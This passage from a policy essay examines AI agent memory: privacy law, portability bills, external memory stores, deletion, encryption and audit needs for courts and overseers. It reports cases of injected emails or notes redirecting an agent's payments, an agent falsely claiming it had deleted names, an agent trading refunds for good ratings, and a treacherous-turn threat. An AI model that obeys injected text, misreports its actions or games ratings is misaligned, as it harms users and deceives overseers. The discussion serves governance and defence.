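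Zhang and Zhu apply the rule's three conditions to agent memory. The rule protects information, which includes memory. It protects the user's equipment, including phones and computers. It also covers storing information and reading it back later, as memory does. European regulators have said that the rule extends beyond traditional cookies, and agent memory serves some of the same purposes as cookies, such as recognizing a returning user and tailoring the service to them.

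This is a persuasive case that the rule applies, but the exception could matter more in practice. An agent that saves a seat preference after its user says "remember this" is clearly doing what the user requested, but this is less clear when the agent writes notes on its own initiative. A provider also can't claim that notes on the user's device never reach the company if the agent sends them to a model on the provider's servers, as Claude Code does.

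Applying the cookie rule could backfire, because a provider could escape it by moving memory from the device to its own servers, where the GDPR would still apply but the cookie rule would not. Zhang and Zhu worry that this would discourage on-device storage, which intrudes less on privacy. They suggest using the EU's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify its digital laws, to clarify that a planned exception for explicitly requested services can include agent memory. That would remove the incentive to move memory to the cloud, but it would also remove a consent requirement that might give users some say over the notes an agent saves automatically.

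### State bills on moving AI memory

In 2026, two US state bills proposed portability rights specifically for AI: Kentucky's House Bill 559 (Kentucky General Assembly, *An Act relating to data privacy, portability, and interoperability*, 2026) and California's Assembly Bill 2169 (CalMatters, *AB 2169*, 2026). Both use the term "contextual data" for what a user gives an AI system and what surrounds their interactions with it, including prompts, conversation histories, files and preferences. Utah already has a similar law (Utah Legislature, *Utah Digital Choice Act*, 2025), but it covers only social media.

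| | Kentucky HB 559, as introduced | California AB 2169, as amended in April 2026 | Utah Digital Choice Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers AI memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inferences | Not named in the definition | Expressly included | Excluded |
| Deadline for a copy | Five business days | Five business days | Five business days, from July 2027 |
| Live sharing | Required between AI systems | Required between AI systems where technically feasible | Required between social media services |
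| Duty on AI companies to delete | Yes, on request | None | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, after 30 days to fix the violation; up to $7,500 per continued violation | Attorney general; up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional | State consumer protection division; fines of up to $2,500 per violation |

California's bill would have closed the gap left by European portability rules, because its definition includes "any model-generated or inferred data" linked to a user's interactions. Kentucky's bill refers to "any context associated with the user's interactions", which may or may not cover inferred memories. One argument that it does is that the bill explicitly exempts social media companies, but not AI companies, from handing over inferences.

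However, both bills exclude trade secrets, which would give companies a legal basis for claiming that their insights about users are proprietary. A court would have to decide whether the sentence "User prefers aisle seats" can be a trade secret, though the method that produced it seems a much better candidate.

The bills also don't fit agents that one company builds on another company's model. Both exempt a business that only uses a model through a programming interface or license, except that it must forward the user's request to the company that supplies the model. If the business that built the agent stores the memory, the request goes to a company that doesn't have it. Kentucky's bill also defines a "user" as someone who uses a social media service, so, read literally, it gives no rights to people who use only an AI assistant.

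Live sharing goes beyond a one-time copy because an AI company would have to run an interface through which other systems the user chose could read the user's contextual data and receive notice of anything new or updated. If a user corrected an allergy in one agent, the others could receive the correction, but a false record could spread the same way. Neither bill requires that the other systems be notified of deletions, so a record the user erased in one place might remain everywhere else.

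The Kentucky bill expressly ruled out private lawsuits, so users could not have enforced it themselves. If a provider ignored a request, the user would have depended on the attorney general to take up the case, and the provider could have avoided damages by complying within 30 days of a formal notice.

California's Assembly privacy committee approved AB 2169 by 8 votes to 2 on April 21, 2026. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group CalBroadband opposed it. Two days later the Assembly amended the bill to require live sharing only "to the extent it is technically feasible". The Appropriations Committee held it on May 14, before it reached a floor vote.

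Utah's act, which took effect on July 1, 2026, doesn't cover AI assistants. From July 2027, it requires social media companies to get a person's consent before sharing their data as part of another user's network of contacts and posts. The Kentucky and California AI bills would let a user send an agent's memory to another system without the consent of the colleagues and relatives it mentions.

### The case for provider control

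Providers offer convenience. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a user who explains once how their team defines its metrics, after which every quarterly business review uses the right definitions. A correction takes effect everywhere at once. The user doesn't have to choose a storage service, back up the memory or reconcile two versions of it.

Security is a more serious argument for letting providers hold the memory. Most people would not protect sensitive records as well as a large company can, and a provider can fix a flaw for all its users at once. Anthropic encrypts stored memory and refuses to save government ID or financial account numbers, even when a user asks. Holding the memory also lets a provider respond to danger. OpenAI still makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even for people who have switched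 memory off.

But a provider that keeps outsiders away from a memory store can still mishandle its contents. In a proof-of-concept test, Jarin and colleagues found that Gemini leaked remembered details to the recipients of emails it sent, at a rate of 31.9%. Encryption doesn't prevent such leaks, because the agent has legitimate access to the memory.

Product quality is a weaker reason for the provider to hold the memory. Jung and colleagues found that Claude Code benefits from its built-in memory, yet it keeps its notes as files on the user's machine. An agent must be able to read good records when it needs them, but the provider doesn't have to store them. Providers could reply that most users don't want to manage a folder of text files, and they would probably be right.

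Provider control also makes it harder for users to leave. Android Authority observed that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their history and memory. Google and Anthropic have both responded with import tools, which suggests that competition can reduce the problem without a law. Both companies have users copy and paste their memories, and Google also lets them upload a file of their old chats. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user asks the old assistant to list everything it remembers and pastes the answer into Claude, so anything missing from the answer is not transferred. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work.

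Companies have a stronger incentive to make it easy for users to join than to leave, and they benefit from the memory users import. Google treats imported memory like other Gemini activity and may use it to train its models.

Defaults matter even to users who never intend to leave. Xu and colleagues point out that the existing controls make people act at the wrong moment. Switching off memory altogether also loses the useful records. To delete individual records, users must first find them. A temporary chat works only if the user chooses it before saying anything sensitive, and some of the people surveyed had written while distressed, drunk or short of sleep.

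Xu and colleagues built an alternative called FENCE, in which users choose once which categories of information to protect, and the software keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory. All 15 categories are protected by default. In a one-hour study, 15 people found FENCE more usable and trustworthy than cleaning up memory afterwards. They were a receptive group, since all of them had previously wanted an AI to forget something. The study was also too short to show whether they would tolerate the lost personalization over months.

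Anthropic already does something similar by keeping health, religion, politics and other sensitive topics out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in. Providers can therefore set protective defaults voluntarily. But the categories in FENCE are broader and include topics such as loneliness or looking for a new job while still employed.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose making some of these controls a legal duty. After studying 22 agent systems, they recommend that regulators require agent memory to be open to inspection and editing, and limit the number of clicks needed to reach it. They accept that companies already have reasons to offer such controls, which make products easier to use, but they want the law to require them so that a company can't remove them later for its own convenience or under market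 pressure.

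## Can memory be kept apart from the company that runs the agent?

Memory can largely be kept apart from the company that runs the agent if it consists of text stored outside the model. But the company still sees every record its agent reads, and moving a record elsewhere doesn't erase the copies and conclusions the company already has.

The property, fiduciary and cooperative models all need memory to be kept apart from the provider to work in practice. Otherwise, a user, trustee or cooperative could legally own every record while the only working copy sat on the provider's servers. They could tell the provider to delete a record or hide it from an agent, but they would have to trust it to do so, and they could lose everything if it closed the account. If they kept the records in their own store, they could refuse a request for a record themselves.

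Memory can be kept apart from the company that runs the agent because the agent remembers by reading notes, which another party can store. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes an AI system that remembers its user as "simply designed to read selected notes". In Apple's tests of Claude Code and Hermes, adding a separate memory system often improved on the built-in memory, so good memory doesn't have to come from the agent's maker.

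### How an agent uses an external store

Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a workshop report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a store that several agents can query. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Chicago. The user's store holds a seat preference, a travel budget, some therapy notes, and a record that the user has had knee surgery and needs a wheelchair at airports until June. The booking would go like this:

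1. The agent identifies itself with an access token, a digital pass that shows which agent it is and what the user has allowed it to do. The store checks the token.
2. The agent asks for records it needs to book a flight to Chicago.
3. The store works out which records this agent may see, picks the ones the task requires and removes unrelated details. It returns the seat preference, the budget and the need for a wheelchair until June. It holds back the therapy notes and the surgery.
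4. The agent books an aisle seat and a wheelchair. The store logs which agent read which records, and when.
5. The agent has noticed that the user rejected two early flights, so it proposes a new record: "User avoids departures before 9 a.m."

The Data Transfer Initiative, an organization that promotes moving personal data between services, warns in *AI & Data Portability* that one agent could impersonate another. Many memory stores would connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI applications request data and actions from outside services. MCP makes authorization optional, so a store could follow the standard without checking whether an agent is authorized. The store can limit which records it shares, but it can't see whether an agent uses them for a purpose other than the one it stated.

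The third step largely determines how useful the agent is. An external store with a filter as strict as the one in the PersistBench tests would protect the user's privacy, but the agent would make bad bookings because it wouldn't get the records it needed.

For the fifth step, Stanford HAI wants the store to keep an agent's inferences separate from what the user has declared. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly proposes that agents should normally have no right to write to the store. They would instead submit proposals, and the user, or a policy the user controls, could accept, revise or reject them. This would supply the missing validation step, though a policy would probably have to handle routine proposals. The provider would still have some influence, because its agent would determine what is proposed and how it is worded.

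The essay's author tried keeping such a store in three places. A folder of text files on a laptop was easy to read and move, but agents running elsewhere couldn't reach it. A web server solved that problem but made the author responsible for keeping it secure. The third version, an early prototype, stores and syncs the data through Apple's iCloud and would let the user export everything as plain text at any time.

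The author concludes that users can control a store without running it, as long as they can inspect it, set permissions and take all of its contents with them when they leave. That would also help trustees and cooperatives, since they could hire a storage company. But the author also suggests Google or Microsoft as possible homes for the store, and if a Gemini user chose Google, the same company would again run the agent and store its memory.

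### The Human Context Protocol and the memory hub

Personal data stores are an old idea. Solid, a project started by the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, lets people keep their data in "pods" and grant or revoke access to them. Stanford HAI says pods have had limited uptake because they are hard to host, their ecosystem is immature, and they offer weak support for permissions expressed in ordinary language. It expects language models to help, because people can now state and update their preferences by talking to an assistant. Agents that work across many applications also make a shared store more valuable.

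Shah, South and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, propose the Human Context Protocol (HCP), a layer of preferences that the user writes in ordinary language and shares selectively with AI systems. HCP connects an AI application to a memory manager, the software that stores and finds records, however each is designed internally. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol*, an HCP server offers three functions, which show the model how the preferences are organized, search them, and update them. Shah and colleagues have built a working prototype.

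In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) propose a broader store called a memory hub. The user would choose a server to hold conversations, summaries, logs of the tools an agent used, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software search text by meaning. AI applications would read from and write to the hub and treat it as the authoritative version. To make this work, they want a standard "memory server profile" for MCP. In August 2025 they found that memory servers already existed but each could offer different functions and handle consent differently.

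| | Human Context Protocol | Memory hub |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main contents | Preferences and context in ordinary language | Conversations, summaries, embeddings and tool logs |
| What it standardizes | How applications learn the structure of preferences, search them and update them | Functions, data fields, access limits, consent and security for memory over MCP |
| Stage when proposed | Working prototype | Proposal, with memory servers available but no common profile |
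| Main attraction for a provider | Useful context about a new user from the first day | The same, with legal pressure if providers stay out |

The hub would be more useful after something went wrong, because its tool logs could help show what an agent did. A store of preferences might show that the user liked aisle seats but not that the agent had paid for one. But the hub would expose far more data if someone broke into it.

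Neither design gives a leading provider much reason to join. The HCP group's position paper, *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, lists easier switching between providers among the benefits. That would help a new company serve a rival's customers well from the first day, but an established company would be making it easier for its own customers to leave. Moure and colleagues conclude that AI companies have "every reason to hoard user context and no compelling reason to share it". When they wrote, OpenAI didn't let outside developers read a user's ChatGPT memories through a programming interface, even with the user's consent.

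Supporting an open protocol doesn't commit a company to staying open either. Anthropic created MCP, but Moure and colleagues report that Anthropic temporarily cut off direct access to Claude models for Windsurf, a coding application that its competitor OpenAI was about to buy.

They would start with a common standard that makes joining cheaper, and ask regulators to confirm that existing portability rights cover AI memory. They would also require major model providers to open users' memory to accredited developers at no charge. If providers still locked memory in, competition authorities could treat a requirement to use the provider's own memory store as illegal tying, which means making customers take one product to get another.

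Moure and colleagues cite open banking as a precedent. EU law requires banks to give licensed companies access to customers' account data, while US banks and financial technology companies developed a voluntary standard that now serves 114 million customer connections. This shows that companies can share sensitive data securely at scale. But as Moure and colleagues accept, bank records are much more uniform than AI context. A payment has an amount and a date, whereas a memory such as "User is anxious about money" could come from a direct statement or a guess, and could be out of date within a week.

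*Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data* (Riley, 2025) sets out DTI's principles for portability, which include transfers "on a reciprocal basis". Reciprocity could be a stronger incentive than a technical standard, because providers already want to import memory from their competitors. If companies had to export memory in the same form they wanted to receive it, a company that refused would lose potential customers.

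Providers also have a good reason to hesitate before joining a shared store, because their agents would act on records written by other companies' agents, including false ones. Stanford HAI warns that errors could spread from system to system and calls for rules on which company is liable. Until such rules exist, a provider that joined could face complaints about a mistake it didn't make.

### What a user can move today

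Few people have an external store, so most who change assistants have to export their memory and import it into the new one. They could take their raw chat history, a written summary or a set of structured records.

| | What it preserves | What it loses | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw chat history | The user's own words, in context | Corrections the user made to memory outside the chats | Google and Meta import chat files |
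| Written summary | The old assistant's main conclusions | Often the source and date of each conclusion, and whether the user ever said it | Claude and Gemini import summaries |
| Structured records | Each memory with its source, date and limits | Anything the format has no field for | No common standard |

Transferring raw history lets the new assistant draw its own conclusions, but it also transfers abandoned plans and other people's secrets. A summary is easier to check. In the launch demo for Google's import tool, the user pastes in a "User Onboarding Memory Log", described in its text as "a durable synthesis" of stored memories. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) objects that such a log contains more of what a system inferred the user meant than of what the user said. The new assistant may then treat the old one's guesses as facts.

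Structured records could prevent this by labeling each memory as stated or inferred. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) suggests that a shared format may matter less for AI than for older services, because an AI importer might be able to interpret data in any layout. That is probably true of the content, but no importer can recover information that the exporter left out. If a summary contains only "User pays invoices under $50", the new agent can't tell whether this describes a habit or a permission to pay without asking.

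DTI has published a specification for exporting AI conversations, which should mainly help with raw history. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) proposes an open standard for moving memory itself between companies. The paper says there is currently "no way to move" memory between vendors, although Google and Anthropic have copy-and-paste tools for this. Its complaint that users can't prove a vendor has deleted their memory is harder to answer.

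Users can also convert an export themselves. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) describes Context-use, an open-source program that runs on the user's own machine and turns archives such as full ChatGPT histories into context for agents like OpenClaw. The agent can use this context without access to the original accounts.

Existing import tools make it hard to choose which parts of a history to bring to a new assistant. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, built an open-source tool called Selective Memory to address this. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains how it works. Users download their history from ChatGPT or Claude and open it in the tool, which uses keywords and text patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, including those about health, money or location. They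 choose which conversations to keep and what to black out, then save the edited file for the new assistant. The tool runs entirely on the user's device, so CDT doesn't receive the history.

Simple rules like these will miss some conversations. Someone can describe an illness without using a word on the list, and a conversation about a protest may be harmless in one country and dangerous in another. The user also has to install the programming language Python and review conversations individually, which is a lot of work for someone with years of chats. Downloading the full history is also risky, because anyone who seizes or steals the device can read it. CDT calls the tool "a demonstration to prompt action from prominent AI companies", and Tech and Social Cohesion wants those companies to build the same choices into their export and import tools.

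### What stays behind

Selective Memory limits what the new provider receives, but the old provider still has the whole history. Moving memory means copying it, and deleting the original afterwards may leave other copies. If the user in the Chicago example deletes the record of the knee surgery, traces could remain in:

- the provider's logs, which may include the conversation in which the user mentioned the surgery;
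- a search index, which may hold an embedding made from the record;
- a summary that now describes the user as someone who needs a wheelchair at airports;
- the airline's agent, which may have saved its own note about the wheelchair;
- the weights of a model, if the provider trained it on the conversation.

Ding and colleagues call this kind of deletion "a retrieval edit, not an erasure", because the software stops finding the record but doesn't destroy everything that came from it. One of the five conditions they say any agent with persistent memory should meet is deletion propagation, which means that deleting a record extends to the copies and conclusions derived from it.

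Derived copies matter because an agent acts on whatever it retrieves, even if the original is gone. If the summary survives, the agent may order a wheelchair in September. Deleting only the original can make matters worse. The original said that the user needed the wheelchair until June, and if the summary left out that date, the agent no longer has any record of it. The user won't be able to find the cause of the order either.

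The store must link each summary and index entry to the records it was derived from, so that the software can find these copies when the user deletes a record. It can then remove the index entry and rewrite the summary from the remaining records. Deleting the whole summary would be simpler but would also discard its information about seats and budgets. The access log becomes another copy if it quotes the records. A log that stores only reference numbers avoids this, but after a deletion it would show that an agent had read something without showing what.

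The log also lists which outside agents received the record, so the store can send them deletion requests, but it can't enforce them. Stanford HAI wants the system's trustworthiness to rest on operations that the store can enforce rather than on "voluntary downstream compliance". Once an agent has read a record, though, the user depends on the agent's provider to honor a deletion request. Stanford HAI leaves open how withdrawing consent should take effect across connected services.

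The O'Reilly essay accepts that agents will keep their private inferences about the user. This is a large concession, because a provider could gradually build a second memory from everything its agent reads in the user's store. A contract or law could forbid this. The technical protection is to give the agent less data, so the selection in the third step matters for deletion as well as privacy.

Memory is hardest to delete once it is in a model's weights. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* warns that models can memorize sensitive information and repeat it in their answers. A provider could retrain the model from scratch without the deleted data, but *The AI right to unlearn*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the computation needed to do this after every request "astronomical". Methods that need less computation adjust the finished model but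 often leave traces of the data, and researchers haven't agreed on a test for whether a model has forgotten something. Keeping memory out of training is far easier, but an external store doesn't guarantee this, because the provider could still train on the records its agent has read.

### What encryption can and cannot hide

Encryption makes a record unreadable to anyone without the key, so the protection depends on who has the key. If the provider encrypts its servers and keeps the key, a thief can't read a stolen disk, but the provider can still read everything. With end-to-end encryption, only the user's devices have the key, and the company that stores the memory sees scrambled text. A trustee or cooperative could use the same method to keep records with a storage company that can't read them.

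But the models that agents commonly use work on readable text. To book the Chicago flight with a model on the provider's servers, the user's device has to decrypt the relevant records and send them. Encrypting the connection keeps eavesdroppers out, but the provider still receives the records in readable form. The provider also sees the request and the result, which can reveal information from records it wasn't sent. For instance, it never receives the record of the surgery, but it can guess a lot from an order for a wheelchair.

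Choosing which records an agent uses can expose even more of them. According to Stanford HAI, most memory systems rely on models on outside servers to summarize, filter and find memories. Those models may therefore read records that the agent never uses. MemoryPlugin, which sells memory shared between AI tools, concedes in *Memory Across Tools* that making such a product easy for non-technical people to use generally means storing their memories on a server without end-to-end encryption. Its founder says that encrypting the database is possible but limits what the product can do. A server can't readily search text that it can't decrypt, though the company also has an interest in presenting its design as unavoidable.

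Stanford HAI prefers choosing the records on the user's device, or on another machine the user controls. A small local model would handle sensitive work and pass material to a larger remote model only with the user's explicit permission. Small models can't yet do all of this reliably, and Stanford HAI lists training them for memory tasks as one of the next steps. If the agent's main model also ran on the device, its provider wouldn't need to see any records, although the airline would still learn about the wheelchair. If the main model runs on the provider's servers, the user can keep the therapy notes private but has to reveal the seat preference, the budget and the need for a wheelchair to the provider.

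## What do courts and safety overseers need from an agent's memory?

A court deciding who must pay for a harm needs proof of what the agent's memory held at the time, who put it there, and whether the agent acted on it. It also needs to know that nobody has altered the evidence since. A safety overseer needs to keep checking what is in memory so that it can notice trouble and step in before more people get hurt.

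These needs can conflict, because deleting a dangerous record may prevent further harm but destroy evidence that someone already harmed needs. The overseer should therefore copy the memory and suspend the record instead of deleting it. This works only if someone has the authority to do both and the memory system supports it.

### Tracing one wrong payment

Suppose a small design firm lets an agent pay its bills. On March 3 the agent reads an email about a paper supplier's new bank details and saves a record: "Pay Alder Paper at the account ending 4471." On June 9 it pays an $8,200 invoice into that account, which turns out not to be the supplier's. A fraudster may have sent the email, or the supplier may have mistyped a digit.

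The bank statement shows that the firm's agent sent the money, and the memory store contains a sentence with an account number. An investigator needs the history around that sentence to find out how the mistake happened.

| Question | Record that answers it | What it might show here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote the instruction? | The write entry, with its source, date and a label for how far to trust the source | The agent, on March 3, from an email nobody had verified |
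| When did the agent retrieve it? | A retrieval log linked to the payment | At 9:14 on June 9, seconds before paying |
| Who could have corrected it? | The history of permissions over the record, and of any warnings | The bookkeeper and the provider, but neither received a warning |
| What else did it affect? | Links from the record to later summaries, messages and actions | Payments in April and May, and a note in the accountant's agent |

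Knowing that the agent wrote the record does little to establish who is at fault, because the number could have come from the bookkeeper or from the email. If the bookkeeper typed it, the firm made the mistake, but if the agent took it from an email, the provider has to explain why its software let an email become a standing payment instruction. Ding and colleagues propose attaching a source and a trust label to every memory event, so that an outside message can be told apart from a user's instruction however persuasive its wording. They also cite work showing that agents misattribute facts and invent authority for them when a memory's source has been lost.

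The retrieval log shows that the software gave the record to the model just before the payment. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the record caused the mistake, since a model can receive a record without it affecting what the model does. An investigator could rerun the June 9 task with and without the record, several times each because agents can act differently on identical inputs. If the money goes to the wrong account only when the record is present, it is fairly clear that the record was the cause. The investigator can only run this test if someone has kept the original model version, instructions and context.

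Courts and overseers can't rely on the agent's explanation alone to learn why it paid. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. It also describes a case in which an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, when it had removed them from a memory file but they were still in the session's context.

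The investigator needs the permissions as they stood between March and June to work out who could have corrected the record. Ding and colleagues use a counter, the "permission epoch", that goes up whenever someone's authority changes. If the bookkeeper left in May, it would show that she could have fixed the record in April but not in June. Someone with the power to correct a record may still have had no reason to look at it. The provider could technically edit every customer's memory but may have known nothing about this supplier. That would change if the supplier had written in April to confirm its old account number and the agent had stored both numbers without telling anyone.

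An investigator who stopped at the June invoice would miss the payments in April and May, and the accountant's agent might repeat the error. Finding those payments requires links from the record to the later actions that relied on it. The software has to create these links when the agent acts, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them months later from a list of payments.

### Why responsibility is hard to assign

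Even with a perfect history of the agent's memory, a court would still have to consider how several parties contributed to the loss. The model developer trained a model that takes account numbers from emails at face value. The provider built software that saves such numbers without checking them. The firm let the agent pay up to $10,000 without approval, and its bookkeeper had clicked "don't ask again".

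US agency law, which governs one person acting for another, assumes an identifiable principal who gives instructions and an identifiable agent who follows them. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents don't fit this model, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does, and the user can't see most of this. Without internal logs or the developer's instructions to the model, a court may be unable to tell whether a harmful act reflects too little testing, a known risk that the company ignored, or a deliberate trade-off. In the payment case, the provider may never have tested how the agent handles changed bank details, or it may have tested this and decided that customers would dislike confirming every change. A court would probably judge these two possibilities very differently.

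One possible answer is *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their work. Cheong and colleagues think it fits AI awkwardly, because courts ask, for example, whether the employee was serving personal purposes, and agents have none. That objection seems weaker for the wrong payment, since paying invoices was the agent's job. It is harder to say which company counts as the employer, because the design firm set the task but the provider built the system that saved the record.

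Holding the agent liable wouldn't help under current law, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. Cheong and colleagues suggest making it easier to prove a claim against the companies instead. Legislators could impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for defined kinds of harm, or shift the burden of proof when the defendant controls the evidence. Cheong and colleagues cite the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which combines strict liability for defects with presumptions that help a claimant who has less information.

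If a provider holds an agent's memory but can't produce the history of a record in it, a court could presume that the provider's software created the record. This would give providers a reason to keep good histories. The presumption would have to apply against whoever holds the memory, because it would be unfair to a provider whose customer kept the memory in a separate store and lost the logs.

Cheong and colleagues want documentation of which company shaped the system at each stage, where a provider's rules overrode a user's instructions, and where the provider's interests conflicted with the user's goals. They say that companies design today's logs for debugging, so the logs lack much of what a court would need to reconstruct events. They cite the EU AI Act as an example of a law that gives providers, deployers and distributors different obligations.

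A general duty to log what an agent does would not be enough for the design firm. A log of actions would contain the June payment but might omit the March email that caused it. A useful duty would explicitly require records of memory writes, retrievals, corrections and permission changes. It would also set a retention period long enough for the harm to surface, which takes more than three months in this example.

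### Which agent did it?

A court has to connect an action to someone before it can assign responsibility for it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a user who lets an assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the routing.

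Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties every AI action to a human or company that can answer for it, much as banks must know which customer is behind a transaction. Thick identity separates AI agents from one another as lasting units with stable, coherent goals. They think people can't fully supervise long-running agents, so the law will have to give the agents themselves reasons to behave. That will require thick identity, because penalizing the wrong agent deters nothing. The argument is practical and doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious.

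They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and an action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried that certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents.

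The certificate provides thin identity directly because it leads back to the owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge over time. AI systems need resources to pursue their goals, so those that control an A-corp should be willing to share its money only with systems that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect incentives and selection to turn A-corps into coherent actors that respond to fines and other liabilities.

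If the design firm's agent worked through an A-corp, the supplier and the bank could quickly find out who owned it. The certificate would authenticate the June payment, but the investigator would still need the memory history to learn that the account number came from an email.

The proposal's main weakness is that thick identity depends on a prediction about how AI systems with property will organize themselves. Arbel and colleagues list accumulated memories among the things that shape an AI's objectives, and memories change. The customer-service agent learned to give refunds in exchange for good ratings while its model and job stayed the same. An A-corp could likewise keep its name, owner and certificate while new records changed its agents' goals. A fine for last year's conduct might then penalize agents with different goals.

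Giving AI systems control of property so that the law has something to take away is also risky, because it gives them more power in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues address this objection under the headings of treacherous turns, in which an AI behaves well until it can misbehave without being stopped, and gradual human disempowerment. Thin identity carries much less risk. A registry linking every agent to a responsible person would give courts most of what they need in the payment case, without making the agent the manager of a company.

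### Stopping and repairing a bad record

While the court examines the June payment, an overseer has to prevent another in July. Reading the firm's whole memory would be slow and intrusive, so it makes more sense to start with records that came from an unverified source and can trigger a payment. Finding them is quick if records are labeled with their source and what they can trigger, but nearly impossible if the store holds only sentences.

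Suspending the record should take effect before the next payment. Agents act fast, so a permission that expires after an hour may allow hundreds of transactions. Ding and colleagues describe a formal method that limits a permission by number of uses instead, so the possible damage doesn't depend on the agent's speed. Another method rechecks the conditions for an earlier approval at the moment of execution and blocks the action if they no longer hold.

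Rolling back an agent's memory can cause new harm because the agent may regenerate requests it has already sent, and each looks new to the outside world. If the overseer restored the firm's memory to March 2, the agent might find three invoices marked unpaid and pay them all again. To prevent this, the system must keep a separate record of irreversible actions and return the stored result when the agent tries to repeat one. For a partly finished task, software can run compensating steps, such as canceling an order, but there may be no such step for money that has already left the account it was paid into.

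The overseer also has to check that the repair worked. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which agents violated a user's earlier correction most of the time, even when the correction was present and they could recall it. The study's remedy was to turn each correction into a rule that the agent had to satisfy before completing a task. For the design firm, the software could refuse any payment to a changed account until a person confirms it.

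Warning others matters most when agents share memory, because a bad record can spread faster than checks on each agent can contain it. Here the accountant's agent and any other customers who received the same email need a warning. A provider is well placed to notice that ten firms have saved the same wrong account number in a week. If each firm kept its own memory, nobody would see the pattern, but an overseer could still send the suspicious number to every firm and have each search its own records. That would reveal far less than collecting all the memories.

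### What current systems can report

Researchers have paid more attention to explaining what agents did than to undoing it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 88 address audit and 27 address rollback. Rollback appears in none of the works from before 2025 and in 9.5% of those from 2026. Researchers have only begun to propose measures such as the time an agent system takes to recover.

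Ding and colleagues also built a small test of whether memory systems keep the information an overseer would need. In one episode, a user saves a billing detail, the system restarts and receives the same entry twice, a colleague proposes a different value, and the owner asks for deletion. An ordinary memory test would check only the final answer, but this one also checks whether the deleted value survives in a summary and whether the person who wrote each entry still had permission.

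Across nine such patterns, the test included 15 duties, such as recording a deletion, reporting a conflict or logging a rollback, and 41 checks for leaks, such as a deleted value reappearing. The ordinary memory systems all used the same small language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| System | Duties met, of 15 | Leak checks passed, of 41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference design | 15 | 41 |
| No memory at all | 0 | 41 |
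| Three stores of raw event text | 7 each | 40 each |
| Store of extracted facts, modeled on Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 itself | 3 | 36 |

The reference design applies the test's own rules, so its perfect score shows only that a system can meet all the duties at once. The system with no memory never leaked anything but was useless to an overseer, so Ding and colleagues report the two scores separately.

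The three raw stores had identical scores even though they used different methods to find records. They generally showed whether someone had deleted a value. They couldn't return the current permission after someone revoked one, or a list of rollbacks, because they had no field for either. Extracting facts made the results worse because it turned structured events into plain sentences and dropped the labels.

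A longer episode resembled the design firm's problem. It used a real task from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, in which an agent requests payments for a group dinner. Ding and colleagues added an untrusted note redirecting the money. Across this and two other realistic episodes, the reference design met all nine duties, while the raw stores met four and let the redirecting instructions affect the agent's actions.

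This pilot used small models, and larger ones might infer more from the text, but no model can report a permission change that the system never stored. Ding and colleagues didn't test adding the missing fields to Mem0, which would have been the most useful next experiment. If a permission counter, a deletion list and trust labels closed most of the gap, providers could make their existing products auditable with fairly little work.

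### When a court stops deletion

The conflict between a user's right to delete and a litigant's need for evidence has already reached a US court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI, and other news outlets joined. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of how it used their journalism, but OpenAI was erasing chats that users had deleted.

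On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). Three days later she refused to reconsider. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business use of its API, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. Ordinary users therefore had less control over deleting their chats than large organizations did.

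OpenAI argued in a formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users without evidence to justify it. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the company's arguments. Dataconomy reports that he emphasized OpenAI's terms of service, which allow it to keep data for legal requirements.

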